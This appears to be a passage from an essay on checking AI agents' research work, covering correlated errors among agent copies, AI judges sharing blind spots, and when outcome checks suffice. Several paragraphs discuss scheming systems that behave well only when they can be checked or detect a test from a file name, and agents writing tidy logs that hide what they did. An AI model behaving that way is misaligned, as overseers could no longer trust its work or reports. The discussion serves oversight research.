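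In an independent replication, other people collect new data or analyse the problem in their own way. This is the broadest check because it can expose lucky results, hidden choices and faulty instruments without anyone guessing beforehand what went wrong. The check is weaker the more the two teams have in common. Le Verrier and Adams worked separately, but they started from the same rule for Neptune's distance and both got the distance wrong.

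### Agents that make the same mistakes

Replication takes little human labor when AI agents do it, but copies of one agent are not independent of each other as separate researchers would be. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that agents' errors may be more alike than people's because the agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods. For example, agents trained to score well on the same flawed reward model will tend to acquire the same biases.

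Ten research papers by AI agents might each give evidence that the next AI system does not secretly pursue goals of its own. The combined evidence would be strong if the papers were independent, but if all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, one mistake in that theory could undermine them all.

The table shows how much this can matter. It assumes that a sound method always passes an agent's check and that each agent misses 30 per cent of unsound methods. It compares agents whose misses are independent with agents that all miss the same 10 per cent of unsound methods but whose other misses are independent.

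| Number of agents that approve | Likelihood ratio, independent misses | Likelihood ratio, some shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 37 | 9.1 |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 10 |

If every agent misses the same one in ten unsound methods, the ratio cannot exceed 10, no matter how many agents approve.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training can make the remaining errors harder to find. For example, an agent's work might contain 80 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they would not. If training on reviewers' approval removes nine tenths of the noticeable errors, 8 of them remain. The total falls from 100 to 28, but reviewers would miss 20 of those 28, so a clean review is less reassuring than the improvement suggests.

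Reviewers may not think to look for some of an agent's errors, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether an AI system is scheming, which means secretly working towards its own goals, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The system under test could read the name and behave well.

These arguments describe what could happen and do not measure how much agents' errors overlap. Human scientists also share training, assumptions and fashions. The overlap can be measured by planting faults and having two auditors look for them. If each auditor misses 30 per cent of the faults and their errors are independent, both should miss the same 9 per cent or so. If both miss the same 25 per cent, the second auditor catches few of the faults that the first missed.

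An audit can also miss faults if the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes. The judge in AutoResearchEval was a Claude model, and so was Opus 4.8, which ran the agent with the fewest recorded faults. That agent had 1,396, while the agent on Qwen3.7-Max had 1,818. Opus 4.8 may have done better work, but the judge may also have missed the kinds of mistake that both models make. A judge from another developer would help to find out, although it would have learned from much of the same text. Rerunning code and collecting new measurements are better safeguards because their results do not depend on a model's opinion.

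### Judging outputs and judging processes

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, though most real judgements use some of both. A physicist can check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by reading it and checking its claims, while someone who knows no physics can ask who wrote it and whether other experts reviewed it.

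The parts of an agent's method also depend on each other. Carlsmith describes a detective who hears a suspect, Bob, give a detailed and consistent alibi. The detail makes the alibi more believable only because Bob would find it hard to invent. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent it easily, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

A prospective test evaluates an agent's output, which is informative because the process hid the outcome from the agent. Reading the agent's trace shows an auditor more of that process, but the agent writes much of the trace itself. A tidy explanation in a log is weak evidence if the agent could have written it whatever it really did. Records that the agent cannot edit, such as a server's list of queries, are better evidence.

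Carlsmith makes a similar point about code review. A manager's review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden on purpose. The review can still be enough if the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest. People often have good evidence that colleagues they have worked with for years are honest, but they have less evidence about a new AI agent.

One approach is to study the agent on problems whose answers people can check, and then ask whether its good behaviour will continue on problems they can't check. Carlsmith's example is an AI that trains on the easiest physics problems and then faces slightly harder ones that people can still grade. If it succeeds, that is some evidence about how it will do on even harder problems. People could test an agent's explanations in the same way, using simulated worlds whose laws are known. This approach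 relies on another claim about range of validity, that good behaviour extends from problems people can check to those they can't. Carlsmith notes that the approach fails if the agent is scheming and behaves well only when people can check.

### When checking the outcome is enough

Auditing every choice an agent made would often be a waste of effort. Suppose a bakery uses an agent's model to predict how many loaves it will sell the next day. The owner tested the model on several weeks of sales at the same shop and will use it in the same way. Each evening the owner sees how wrong the forecast was, and a bad one leaves the shop with a few loaves too many or too few. A mistake in the agent's description of the code would not make the forecasts any less accurate.

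Kirgis and colleagues consider a general form of this view, that "a win is a win" even if an agent succeeds by an unexpected shortcut. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that an agent that succeeds once may fail when its surroundings change slightly. This is a good answer for benchmarks, but a much weaker one for the bakery, where the test and the use are nearly the same.

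Audits also take time and money. The judge in AutoResearchEval normally had up to 90 minutes for each run, and sometimes three and a half hours, while the agents had four hours. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs is cheaper than running many more tests, because an AI judge reads each log only a few times, whereas an agent works through thousands of steps. Rerunning an analysis with one choice changed may double the computing bill, and a randomised trial can take years.

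A rough estimate of what a check is worth is

value = P(fault remains after a pass) × P(check finds it) × cost of leaving it in

If a fault remains with probability 0.4 and an audit would find it with probability 0.8, the audit is worth about $10 to a bakery that stands to lose $30 and $320,000 to a hospital that stands to lose $1 million. This calculation ignores false alarms, which take time and can lead people to discard good work.

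The argument for checking only outcomes also depends on failures being visible and recoverable. In the invented cancer centre, the model's score rose as more patients died, so nobody watching the score would have seen the harm. Carlsmith observes that developers can try again after an error ruins a training run, but an error in the case for an AI system's safety may lead to irreversible harm.

Even when an audit is worthwhile, it need not cover everything. The bakery's owner may wonder whether a lower price would sell more loaves. The owner could test this directly by charging less on randomly chosen days for a few weeks, without auditing the rest of the agent's method. The effect of a lower price can't be determined from the forecasting record, or from a perfect match between the report and the code.
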